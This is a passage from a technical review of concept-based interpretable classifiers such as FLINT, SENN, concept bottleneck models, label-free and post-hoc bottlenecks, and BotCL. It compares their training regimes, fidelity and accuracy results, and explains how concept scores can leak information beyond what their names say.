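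On CIFAR-10, a module could reach 99% fidelity without any joint training. ResNet-18's head is a single layer that computes one score per class. With ten concepts for ten classes, the detector could copy that layer, so that each "concept" was a class score, and the concept head could pass the scores on unchanged. The two heads would then agree on every photograph, and the explanation would contain only the prediction. The same copying is possible on AwA2 and CUB when no annotations fix what the concept scores mean, because there are more concepts than classes. On ImageNet, 100 concepts can't hold 1,000 separate class scores, and fidelity is lowest there.

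On CIFAR-10, the concepts may have come close to copying the class scores. Sarkar and colleagues found that each concept matched features of a single class, which they attributed to the classes having few attributes in common. When they raised the number of concepts to 15, some became duplicates, with two for horses, two for trucks and two for cars. In a test described in the *Supplementary*, ten people chose names for five of the CIFAR-10 concepts and agreed on 90% to 100% of the images. The available names included the classes themselves, so a concept that amounted to "frog" could do well. The reconstruction loss discourages pure copying, because class scores contain little information about what a particular photograph looks like, but nobody measured how well it prevented copying.

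When Parekh and colleagues connected FLINT to the last block of a ResNet, only one concept was active for each image and each concept served a single class. Moving the module to earlier layers made the concepts more varied but the classifier harder to match. In a QuickDraw test that connected the module to one layer at a time, fidelity was 96.0% at the 16th convolutional layer, 85.6% at the 13th and 78.0% at the 9th. An explainer placed near the output has less of the network's computation left to imitate, so some of its fidelity comes from its position.

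With the module on the earlier layers, some concepts were relevant to more than one class. One CIFAR-10 concept responded mainly to wheels and mattered for both trucks and cars. In a survey about ten QuickDraw concepts, 20 people agreed with 77.5% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.7% of the false ones. Most of the respondents had technical degrees, and the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, so the survey is modest evidence that others would understand the concepts unaided.

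Garg and colleagues tried to improve the original framework's concepts by replacing its decoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A generator produces an image from the concept scores and some random numbers. A discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The idea is that better images require more informative concept scores.

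On CIFAR-10, the best of the 21 set-ups reached an accuracy of 91.82%, against 91.68% for the original framework, but its concept-only accuracy was lower, at 90.23% against 90.86%. Only one other set-up beat the original's accuracy. At most one beat the original's concept-only accuracy, and the paper's tables seem inconsistent about that one, with 90.94% in one table and 90.04% in the other. The figures are averages of five runs, but without the spread we can't tell whether a gain of 0.14 points is more than noise.

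The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The best accuracy was 65.49%, compared with 64.46% for the original, and concept-only accuracy rose from 44.65% to 45.05%. All six set-ups with an 11-layer discriminator beat the original's accuracy, while all six with a 19-layer one did worse, in one case by more than six points. The GAN may therefore help on harder data, but only with the right discriminator. Garg and colleagues don't report fidelity, so their results don't show whether the explanations match the classifier any better.

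### Tests that leave out the classifier

In the *Supplementary*, Sarkar and colleagues argue that their explanations are more faithful than post-hoc ones. They measure "faithfulness" by concept-only accuracy. On CUB they report 61.49% for their module without annotations, compared with 43.51% for Grad-CAM and 27.68% for LIME, two methods that highlight the important parts of an image.

The last two figures come from modifying each photograph according to the explanation and running it through the classifier again. The classifier may have done badly because it had never seen such images. The concept head, by contrast, received its usual input and had learned to predict classes from it. The comparison shows that the concept scores contain a lot of information about the class, but not that they explain the classifier better than a post-hoc method would.

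Their intervention test has a more basic problem. They set every concept score above a threshold to zero, let the concept head predict again, and counted lower accuracy as a sign of more faithful explanations. With annotations, the concept head's accuracy on CUB fell to 32.59%, against 36.11% for the bottleneck. But the concept head started 1.6 points lower, so part of that difference existed before the intervention. Accuracy dropped by 30.0 points for the concept head and 28.1 for the bottleneck.

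The drop, however large, applies only to the concept head, because the main head doesn't receive the scores. In a bottleneck, the same edit changes the prediction the user gets. If a doctor corrected a concept in Sarkar's system, the explainer's answer would change but the classifier's would not.

FLINT's version of the test has the same limit, since it gives no information about FLINT's main head. When Parekh and colleagues shuffled the concept scores within each image, the concept head's accuracy fell by 74 to 88 points, while SENN's accuracy fell by at most 17.5. This is good evidence that FLINT's concept head depends on which concepts are active and that SENN's predictions depend on this much less.

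A test of the classifier itself would have to change z or the photograph so that the "red wings" score falls, then check whether the main head's answer also changes. The two heads receive the same z but may use different parts of it. For instance, the main head may rely on the reeds around species A and B, while the concept head relies on the wings. A squared-error fidelity loss can't correct this, because once the two heads give the same probabilities, the loss and its gradient are both zero, whatever each head relies on.

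Parekh and colleagues suggest that the remaining disagreements between FLINT's two heads could be used to flag unreliable predictions. Among the QuickDraw sketches of apples, the main head was right and the concept head wrong in only three cases, and none of the three looked like an apple. Since the main head's prediction was correct in these cases, the disagreement at best indicates that the image is unusual.

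### The same module on a frozen backbone

To find out what joint training contributes, researchers need to compare it with a control in which they train the classifier alone, freeze it, and then fit the same explanation module to it. Neither Sarkar and colleagues nor Garg and colleagues report this experiment. Parekh and colleagues ran it with FLINT, mainly to show that their method also works on a classifier that has already been trained. The table compares the fidelity of this version with that of the jointly trained one, with the spread over repeated runs.

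| Data | Trained together | Fitted to a frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.7 ± 0.1% | 98.6 ± 0.2% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.5 ± 0.1% | 92.8 ± 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.2 ± 0.2% | 89.1 ± 0.5% |
| QuickDraw | 90.8 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 0.3% |

Joint training did clearly better on CIFAR-10, did worse on FashionMNIST, and made almost no difference on the other two datasets. These results are weak evidence that a classifier has to learn alongside its explainer to be explained well.

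Even the gain on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret, because the fidelity loss had a weight of 0.6 in joint training but only 0.3 with the frozen classifier, which would be expected to lower fidelity. Parekh and colleagues halved the weight because, at 0.6, the concepts learned with the frozen classifier had started to turn into class labels. This is some evidence for joint training, which kept the concepts more varied at the higher weight. But the problem occurred on one dataset, and other settings, such as a stronger reconstruction loss, might have prevented it.

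Another of their experiments suggests that the timing of the coupling matters little. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 25 epochs (passes through the data) and varied the epoch in which the fidelity loss began. Fidelity was 93.5% when it began in epoch 3, 93.9% in epoch 10, 92.1% in epoch 14 and 91.2% in epoch 21. It fell to 86.3% when the loss began in epoch 24, which left the concept head almost no time to learn. Accuracy stayed between 84.2% and 85.0% throughout. A classifier could thus do most of its learning without the fidelity loss and still be almost as easy to match. But the reconstruction loss ran from the beginning, so the module was already shaping the backbone before the fidelity loss began.

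The result was different for explanations that use examples instead of concepts. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, explain a prediction by pointing to similar cases in the training data. Their explanation model predicts the class by adding up a new input's similarities to a few training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight. They either trained this model together with the classifier or fitted it to a classifier that was already trained and frozen. In both versions, an extra loss kept the number of examples small.

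The frozen classifiers were accurate, but explanations with few examples often predicted a different class than the classifiers did. Joint training kept accuracy comparable and achieved high fidelity. When Iwata and Yoshikawa gave the fidelity loss more weight, fidelity generally rose and accuracy fell, as one would expect if joint training changes some of the classifier's predictions to match the explainer's. They used small networks and small datasets, the largest with 2,310 examples, and averaged their results over ten random splits.

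The two sets of results probably differ because one explainer is more flexible than the other. After freezing the classifier, Iwata and Yoshikawa could adjust only the weights of the examples. If a few examples can't reproduce the classifier's decisions, the only way left to raise fidelity is to change the classifier. FLINT's module for the larger networks has about 530,000 weights, not counting the decoder, and can learn to imitate a frozen classifier quite well. If so, joint training helps most when the explanation has to be very simple. Simple explanations are the ones people can use, so the benefit could be real, but it comes from making the classifier simple enough for the explanation to match.

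Sarkar's module lies somewhere in between. Its detector and concept head are single layers, but on three of the four datasets it has enough concepts to copy the main head. On ImageNet it has too few, and the concept head disagrees with the classifier on about one photograph in ten despite joint training, so a frozen-backbone control would be most informative there.

Parekh and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee complete faithfulness while the main head and the explainer have different last layers. They add that anyone who puts faithfulness first can discard the main head and classify with the concept head. In their experiments, this would have lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on QuickDraw, 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on MNIST and 3.7 on FashionMNIST.

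## What changes when the prediction must pass through the concepts?

If engineers discard FLINT's main head and classify with its concept head, a wrong concept score can produce a wrong answer, and fixing the score can correct the answer. Self-explaining neural networks and concept bottleneck models also predict from concept scores, but they differ in whether the weights linking concepts to classes stay the same for every image.

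### Weights that change with every image

Linear regression is easy to read because each input feature has one fixed weight, and the output is the sum of the features times their weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the sum but use two neural networks to fill in the numbers. Their model, SENN, computes

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x).

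The network h produces k concept scores, and the network θ produces a weight for each concept and class. If "red wings" has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 2 for species A, it adds 1.6 to A's class score. Each class score is exactly the sum of these contributions, so explaining it doesn't require a surrogate model.

In linear regression, a weight also tells the reader what happens when a feature changes. This fails if the weight changes along with the image. The product rule splits the gradient of the output into two parts:

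∇f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x)·∇hᵢ(x) + Σᵢ hᵢ(x)·∇θᵢ(x).

A reader who treats the weights as fixed accounts only for the first part. SENN's stability penalty is the size of the difference between the full gradient and the first part, which is the size of the second part. When the penalty is zero, the model behaves like a linear one for tiny changes to that image. Training minimises

L = L_class + λ · L_stability + ξ · L_reconstruction,

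where the last term comes from a decoder that rebuilds the image from the concept scores. All three terms reach the concept scores. SENN uses no concept annotations, so users have to interpret each concept from the training images that score highest on it.

Most of SENN's computation can still happen inside θ, the network that sets the weights, where the explanation doesn't show it. Suppose one concept scored 1 on every bird photograph. θ could recognise the species itself and give this concept a weight of 5 for species A on photographs of A, and the same weight for species B on photographs of B. The weighted concept scores would still add up to the model's output, but the reason for each weight would lie inside θ, an ordinary deep network. The stability penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it tests only tiny changes around each training image, so it stays near zero if θ is nearly constant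 around each photograph and changes steeply between them. The reconstruction loss wouldn't prevent it either, because it constrains the concept scores but not θ.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any deep network. They also put most of the model's capacity into θ. For CIFAR-10, h has two convolutional layers with 10 and 20 channels, while θ has five with 64 to 512. This imbalance may explain why SENN lost so little accuracy when Parekh and colleagues shuffled its concept scores.

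The penalty makes explanations more consistent for similar inputs, and SENN's explanations were more stable than those of all the post-hoc methods in the comparison. On handwritten digits, the strongest penalty lowered SENN's accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7%.

### Fixed weights and named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per annotated concept, and train those units to match the annotations. The head uses the same weights for every image, so a concept bottleneck model has no θ(x).

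They compared the three training regimes on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in about 36,000 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying the 200 species in CUB from 112 attributes. In joint training, λ again sets the weight of the concept loss. Joint training approaches sequential training when λ is very large, and gives an ordinary network whose "concept" units could represent anything when λ is near zero.

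In these original results, the knee columns show the root-mean-square error (a typical distance from the right value), and the bird columns show the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
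| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |
| Concepts as an extra task | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

Koh and colleagues fitted linear concept detectors to the ordinary network after training, and these detectors were much less accurate than the bottleneck models' concept scores. Anyone who knows in advance which concepts matter therefore has a good reason to train the model with those concepts.

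The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the birds, it raised the error by 2.4 points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two regimes. The best bird classifier learned the concepts as an extra task, and its predictions did not pass through them. The annotations therefore seem to have helped on the birds, and the loss of accuracy came from requiring the model to predict from the concepts alone.

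### When the two losses pull in opposite directions

Joint training lets the class loss change the concept scores, which can make a correct score worse. Suppose a photograph shows species B, which has red wings, so c = 1. The detector computes a raw number called a logit, and a sigmoid function turns it into a score between 0 and 1, here ĉ = 0.8. In the head, "red wings" has a weight of 3 for species A and 0 for the other species. The head wrongly gives species A a probability of 0.7.

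With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient on A's class score is the predicted probability minus the correct one, or 0.7 − 0. To reach the logit, this passes back through the weight of 3 and the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16:

class gradient = 0.7 × 3 × 0.16 = 0.336.

The concept loss is also a cross-entropy, and its gradient on the logit is

concept gradient = λ · (0.8 − 1) = −0.2λ.

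Training moves the logit in the opposite direction to the sum of the gradients, 0.336 − 0.2λ. This sum is positive for any λ below 1.68, so training lowers the "red wings" score of a bird that has red wings. In independent or sequential training, the detector receives only the concept gradient, so the score rises.

On a photograph of species A with the same score and probability, the class gradient is (0.7 − 1) × 3 × 0.16 = −0.144, so both losses raise the score. Over many photographs, the score could come to measure "species A" more and "red wings" less, which would be leakage.

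The conflict depends on the head's weights. If "red wings" also had a weight of 3 for species B, the class gradient would be 3 × (p_A + p_B − 1) × 0.16, where p_A and p_B are the predicted probabilities. Their sum can't exceed 1, so the class loss would never lower the score on this photograph.

In the main bird experiments, Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and connected the head directly to the logits. With the numbers from the example, the class gradient would then be 2.1 and the concept gradient −0.002. Yet the joint model had the lowest concept error of the three, at 3.1%.

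One likely reason is how they prepared the annotations. If most crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. Each species therefore had a single list of concepts, and a detector that recognised the species could get every concept right. The error rate is also a coarse measure, because a predicted probability that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 still counts as "present". They also chose λ to give the highest class accuracy among models that kept high concept accuracy, which ruled out the worst cases of drift.

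### Bottlenecks on a frozen backbone

Engineers can avoid this conflict by fixing the concept scores before training with the class loss. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) do this with concept directions like those of TCAV, using 50 pairs of pictures for each concept. The class loss trains only a new linear head, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at or near zero.

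The pictures can come from another dataset, so nobody has to annotate the training images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can supply the directions from the concepts' names alone. This works less well for specialised terms such as "blue whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

If the concepts are too few, a second linear layer can predict from the whole representation and add its output to the head's. This residual recovers most of the lost accuracy, but part of the prediction then bypasses the concepts.

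| Data | Original model | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB (accuracy) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The last two datasets contain pictures of skin lesions. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that predicting from eight concepts matches the original model's performance on both datasets. That is nearly true for HAM10000, but on ISIC performance is well below the original's.

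Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, also replaced the human annotator. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class and removed suggestions that were too close to a class name. They used CLIP to rate how well each concept matched each training image, then trained a linear concept layer on the frozen backbone to reproduce the pattern of these ratings. Any concept whose ratings the layer reproduced poorly was dropped. They trained the head on the class labels only after freezing the concept layer.

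The class loss does not train the concept layer, although GPT-3 chose the concepts based on the classes. The resulting model was 72.0% accurate on ImageNet with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.1% for the original network. The classification head used only 25 to 35 concepts per class, few enough for a person to read.

Oikarinen and colleagues report 74.3% accuracy on CUB for their bottleneck and 59.6% for the post-hoc bottleneck, but the comparison is misleading because the original networks differed in accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues measured theirs at 76.7%, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues had measured theirs at 61.2%, even though both papers name the same ResNet-18 as the backbone. Each bottleneck was about two points less accurate than its original network.

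*Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from the network's learned representation instead of starting from a list of names, then names them using models that handle both images and text. It selects a subset, rebuilds the representation from a few of these concepts and trains a linear layer on the result.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes most of these designs with a single formula, the class loss plus λ times the concept loss. Post-hoc bottlenecks have λ = 0. With joint training, that would mean nothing makes the concept scores match their names, but in a post-hoc bottleneck it is harmless because the concept directions are already fixed. How much the class labels shape the concepts therefore depends on both λ and which weights the class loss can change.

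### Concepts learned from the class labels

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents BotCL, which learns concepts without annotations from people or another model. BotCL trains the concepts together with a linear head that receives only the concept scores. An attention map marks where each concept occurs in an image, and users work out the concept's meaning from the images and maps.

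Five losses train the concept layer. The first is the class loss, the second makes the regions that activate a concept look alike across images, the third makes different concepts respond to different things, and the fourth pushes scores towards 0 or 1. The fifth is either a reconstruction loss or a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss rewards similar concept scores for two images of the same class and dissimilar scores for two images of different classes.

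The class labels therefore shape the concepts twice. If photographs of species A and B both score high on "red wings", the contrastive loss penalizes this similarity because the species differ. Differences in the other concepts may offset this, but nothing in the loss preserves a feature that two species really share.

With the contrastive loss, BotCL was 74.0% accurate on CUB, slightly above the 73.1% of an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier. With the reconstruction loss, it was 69.3% accurate. Wang and colleagues explain that a short list of concepts doesn't hold enough information to reconstruct a natural photograph. On ImageNet, BotCL was about as accurate as the ordinary classifier with up to 200 classes, but less accurate with more.

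High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. BotCL had 50 concepts for the 200 species in CUB. Even ten yes-or-no concepts, with exactly five present in each image, allow 252 combinations, enough to give every species its own code. A linear head could identify every species perfectly from such a code. The losses for consistency and distinctiveness make arbitrary codes less likely, and some published attention maps highlight heads, wings and feet.

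### Bottlenecks for text, and recent results

The same structure works for text. A language encoder turns an article into a representation, a concept layer scores concepts such as "athletic performance", and the head predicts a category such as "Sports". In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) built such bottlenecks for text alone and for text with images. For news articles with pictures, they asked a language model to propose the concepts and used similarity scores from other models as annotations.

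The paper's own model, f-CBM, is trained jointly on the class loss, the concept loss and a penalty on leakage. All three update the concept layer, and the encoder is fine-tuned at the same time. Instead of using a linear head, f-CBM passes each concept score through its own learned curve and adds up the results.

Across the designs, these losses train the concept scores:

| Design | What trains the concept scores | Does the class loss reach them? |
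|---|---|---|
| SENN | Class, stability and reconstruction losses | Yes |
| Independent or sequential bottleneck | Concept annotations | No |
| Joint bottleneck | Concept annotations and class loss | Yes |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | Example pictures, or CLIP's text directions | No |
| Label-free bottleneck | CLIP's ratings | No |
| BotCL | Class loss and four others | Yes, and a second loss uses the class labels |
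| f-CBM | Automatic annotations, class loss and leakage penalty | Yes |

Moreau and colleagues compared independent training with three jointly trained models. The table gives their results with the smaller of two backbones. The concept error is again a root-mean-square error, and the last concept-error column shows the lowest value among the joint models.

| Data | No bottleneck | Independent | Joint (range) | Concept error, independent | Concept error, best joint |
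|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (text) | 90.6% | 86.6% | 90.6–91.0% | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| DBpedia (text) | 100.0% | 97.3% | 99.2–99.3% | 0.045 | 0.069 |
| N24News (text and images) | 98.5% | 97.3% | 97.7–98.3% | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| CUB, 15 species (text and images) | 91.3% | 66.2% | 69.8–79.3% | 0.121 | 0.200 |

Independent training gave the lowest accuracy and the lowest concept error in every row, and also with the larger backbone. This trade-off is expected, but the joint models also differed from the independent one in other ways, such as their heads and concept losses. N24News allows a fairer comparison. An ordinary joint bottleneck with a linear head reached 98.1% accuracy there, 0.8 points higher than independent training.

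The concept errors also need careful interpretation, because they measure agreement with other models' similarity scores and not with human judgement. One of the joint models used the label-free bottleneck's concept loss, which compares the pattern of the scores but ignores their scale. Its concept errors were above 1.2 throughout, and some of that may come from a difference in scale.

The bird results are surprisingly poor. The best joint model reached 79.3% accuracy on 15 species, while Koh and colleagues' joint model reached 80.1% on all 200. The backbones and training data differ, so the automatic annotations may be only part of the reason.

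Researchers disagree about sequential training. Moreau and colleagues say it combines the drawbacks of the other two regimes, joint and independent training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* presents it as a good compromise, because the class loss can't distort the concepts and the head learns from the same kind of scores it will receive in use. Neither paper tests all three regimes on the same data. In the 2020 results, sequential training did as well as joint training on the knee data, with a slightly lower concept error, but on the bird data it was no better than independent training.

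Accuracy under sequential training has hardly changed since 2020. A sequential bottleneck with a linear head reached 76.5% on CUB in 2025, against 75.7% in 2020. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* also tried a head that is easier to read. It learns a yes-or-no list of concepts for each species and picks the species whose list is closest to the concept scores. This head was 76.0% accurate, only half a percentage point below the linear head.

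### What the structure guarantees

In a bottleneck without a residual, two images with the same concept scores always get the same prediction, however different they look. SENN offers a weaker guarantee, because its weights also depend on the image. Correcting a bottleneck's concept scores can also improve its predictions. When Koh and colleagues replaced the scores for two of the ten knee concepts with the radiologists' values, the error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

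The structure does not guarantee that a score measures the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, and replacing its scores with the radiologists' values made its predictions slightly worse. The head had learned to use scores that no longer matched their concepts.

Training the detector without the class loss doesn't guarantee the meaning of its scores either. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50% of the test images, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. But they got about 7% of the concepts wrong, roughly twice as many as on the original photographs, whether training was independent, sequential or joint. Pasting may have made the birds harder to recognise, but more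 likely the scores named after wings and beaks also depended on the background.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the direction of the concept loss. An ordinary bottleneck learns to predict each concept from its part of the representation, so that part must contain the concept but can also contain other information. The paper proposes a minimal concept bottleneck model, which also learns to predict that part of the representation from the concept, so anything the concept can't account for counts as an error.

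## Why can a concept score carry more information than its name says?

A concept such as "red wings" is either present or absent, but most detectors output a number between 0 and 1. The head can use differences between those numbers that are unrelated to wings. This extra information is called leakage, and researchers define it with mutual information.

### Two kinds of leakage

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If four bird species are equally common, someone who hasn't seen the photograph has 2 bits of uncertainty about the species, because two yes-or-no answers settle it. If two of the species have red wings, learning whether the bird has them leaves two possible species, or 1 bit. The mutual information I(C;Y) between a concept C and the label Y is the average drop in uncertainty about one from learning the other, which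 is 1 bit in this example.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, the score for a concept says more about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

In inter-concept leakage, the score says more about some other concept than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

Both definitions compare the score with the true concept because some overlap between concepts is legitimate. If red wings and a red breast usually occur together, even an accurate "red wings" score carries information about the breast. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts information that reaches the head without passing through the concept scores, for example through the residual layer of a post-hoc bottleneck.

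### Four scores for one concept

Suppose that the detector gives every photograph of a species the same "red wings" score:

| Species | Red wings? | Score | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| B | Yes | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| C | No | 0.30 | 0.357 |
| D | No | 0.05 | 0.051 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector's concept accuracy is 100%. But each species has its own score, so a head that has learned which score belongs to which species can identify the species. The score carries 2 bits of information about the species and the true concept carries 1, so the extra bit is task leakage.

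The same four scores can also leak information about another concept. Suppose that species A and C have long tails and B and D have short ones. True wing colour carries no information about tail length, because half of the red-winged birds and half of the others have long tails. The score identifies the species and therefore the tail length, so there is 1 bit of inter-concept leakage.

In joint training, leakage pays if it lowers the class loss by more than it raises λ times the concept loss. The concept loss is −ln ĉ when the concept is present and −ln(1 − ĉ) when it is absent. Its average over the four species is

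(0.051 + 0.357 + 0.357 + 0.051) / 4 = 0.204.

Scores of exactly 1 and 0 would reduce the concept loss to zero. But the head could then do no better than chance between two species, so its class loss could not fall below ln 2, or 0.693 nats (1 bit). With four different scores, the class loss can approach zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss when the weighted concept loss it adds, 0.204λ, is less than 0.693, which holds for λ below about 3.4.

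With a λ of 5, this code would raise the joint loss, but codes with scores closer to 0 and 1 can still lower it. Scores of 0.999, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.001 still identify all four species, and their average concept loss is only 0.0055, so they lower the joint loss for any λ up to about 125. With 0.9999, 0.999, 0.001 and 0.0001, the limit is about 1,260. In the first of these codes, the gap between A and B is 0.009 instead of 0.25, so the difference between the head's weights for the two species has to be about 28 times as large. The basic joint loss doesn't penalise large weights. For every λ, then, some code is close enough to 0 and 1 to lower the joint loss, so a larger λ alone can't rule out leakage.

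Noise would hide small differences between scores. If every score had a random error of about 0.05, the head could still use a gap of 0.25 but not one of 0.009. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the detector of a standard bottleneck as noise-free, and adds noise to the representation in its own design.

Real training also differs from the example in ways that make a large λ more useful. Engineers often penalise large weights, training stops after a limited number of steps, and no detector gives all photographs of a species exactly the same score. Training may therefore never find a very fine code, even if one exists.

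### Leakage without joint training

Joint training rewards leakage, so researchers initially blamed it for the problem and recommended training the detector without the class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested that advice with sequential training in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*.

In one experiment, a model had to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even, with half the images in each class. A detector scored each image on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and a head used those scores to predict the class. The images included no fours or fives, so the true answer to both concepts was always "no", and a head given the true answers could only guess. A head given the detector's scores was 69% accurate.

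Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the detector's boundary between "yes" and "no", so it retains part of the layout of the data. The "four" scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which they varied most, and those positions alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. The design is extreme because the detector had never seen a four, so its scores were only different degrees of "no" and couldn't measure how much an image resembled one. The detector wasn't trained to encode whether a digit was odd or even, or to remove that information.

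Leakage also appeared when the concepts did occur in the data. In a second experiment, artificial points had two features and belonged to one of three concepts, and the boundary between the two labels cut across the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how well different inputs predicted the label:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Concept scores, after a sigmoid | 89.5% |
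| Concept scores, without a sigmoid | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The version without a sigmoid identified the right concept for only 87.0% of the points, yet its scores predicted the label far better than the true concepts did. The detector had moved the points only slightly, so the head could still recover most of the original boundary. Adding a sigmoid distorted the layout more and lowered the accuracy. A bottleneck's accuracy can therefore depend on the choice of output layer as well as on how well the concepts explain the task.

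They then removed human meaning from the concepts altogether. They drew random boundaries through the space of images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, and labelled every image on one side of a boundary "yes". The head again had to separate odd digits from even ones:

| Number of random concepts | From yes-or-no values | From scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

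A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%. The advantage of scores over yes-or-no values grew from 3.4 points with one concept to 14.1 with a hundred. This is a reason to be cautious about bottlenecks with hundreds or thousands of concepts, because a long list can predict well even if the concepts' names mean nothing.

The yes-or-no values also became more informative as the list grew. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites Mahinpei and colleagues as evidence that yes-or-no concepts leak too, though less. Under the definitions above, that is true only if the predicted values carry more information than the true ones. A hundred true answers to random questions can identify a digit quite well without any leakage by those definitions.

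*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) separates the two effects more clearly by using artificial data in which the true concepts carry no information about the label. A standard bottleneck model still predicted the label with high accuracy from its concept scores. When the head that predicts the label received only yes-or-no concept predictions, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. In these data, the leaked information was in the gradations between yes and no.

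Leakage of this kind can mislead people about the world as well as about the model. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from movement data, using "increased tremors" as a concept. If the tremor score predicts the disease well, a doctor might conclude that increased tremors are a good predictor. But the score may also contain other information about the patient's movements, and its accuracy may come from that information.

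### Missing concepts and blurred photographs

An incomplete concept set adds an incentive to encode extra information in the concept scores, because the true concepts don't supply everything the head needs to predict the label. In their next experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and computed seven input features from them. Each concept was whether one of the numbers was positive, and the label was "yes" if at least two were. They then trained a joint bottleneck with only the concepts for x and y.

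When those two concepts agree, which is half the time, they determine the label. Otherwise the label depends on z, and a model given only the true concepts can do no better than chance. Its best possible accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.25, or 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues write that the maximum is about 83%, but this seems to be a mistake, and their own network reached exactly 75% from the true concepts. The bottleneck was more than 90% accurate for every λ they tried up to 0.1. Its AUROC was 0.999, compared with 0.875 from the true concepts.

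The scores for x and y contained the missing information about z. Each predicted whether z was positive with an AUROC of about 0.75. Because x, y and z were independent, a score that carried information only about its own concept would have had an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy dropped significantly when λ, the weight on the concept loss, was large, so in this experiment training did not compensate for the heavier weight by encoding the extra information in finer differences between scores.

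Adding the missing concept reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. With all three concepts in the bottleneck, each score still predicted the other two concepts with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.67. The concept for x also looked more important in the head than it was in the rule that generated the labels.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding a spare, unnamed unit, hoping it would absorb the missing concept and leave the two named scores free of it. The named scores still predicted z with an AUROC of almost 0.7. The spare unit's AUROC for z was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 over repeated runs, so they conclude that it did not align consistently with the missing concept. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because a score with an AUROC near 0 ranks the cases backwards, which is as informative as ranking them correctly. The wide spread suggests that the unit did learn z in some runs,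 sometimes with its sign reversed.

Another test used concept whitening, a method that trains the units of a representation to be uncorrelated. On a task with handwritten digits, each concept could still be predicted from the units assigned to the other concepts. Correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

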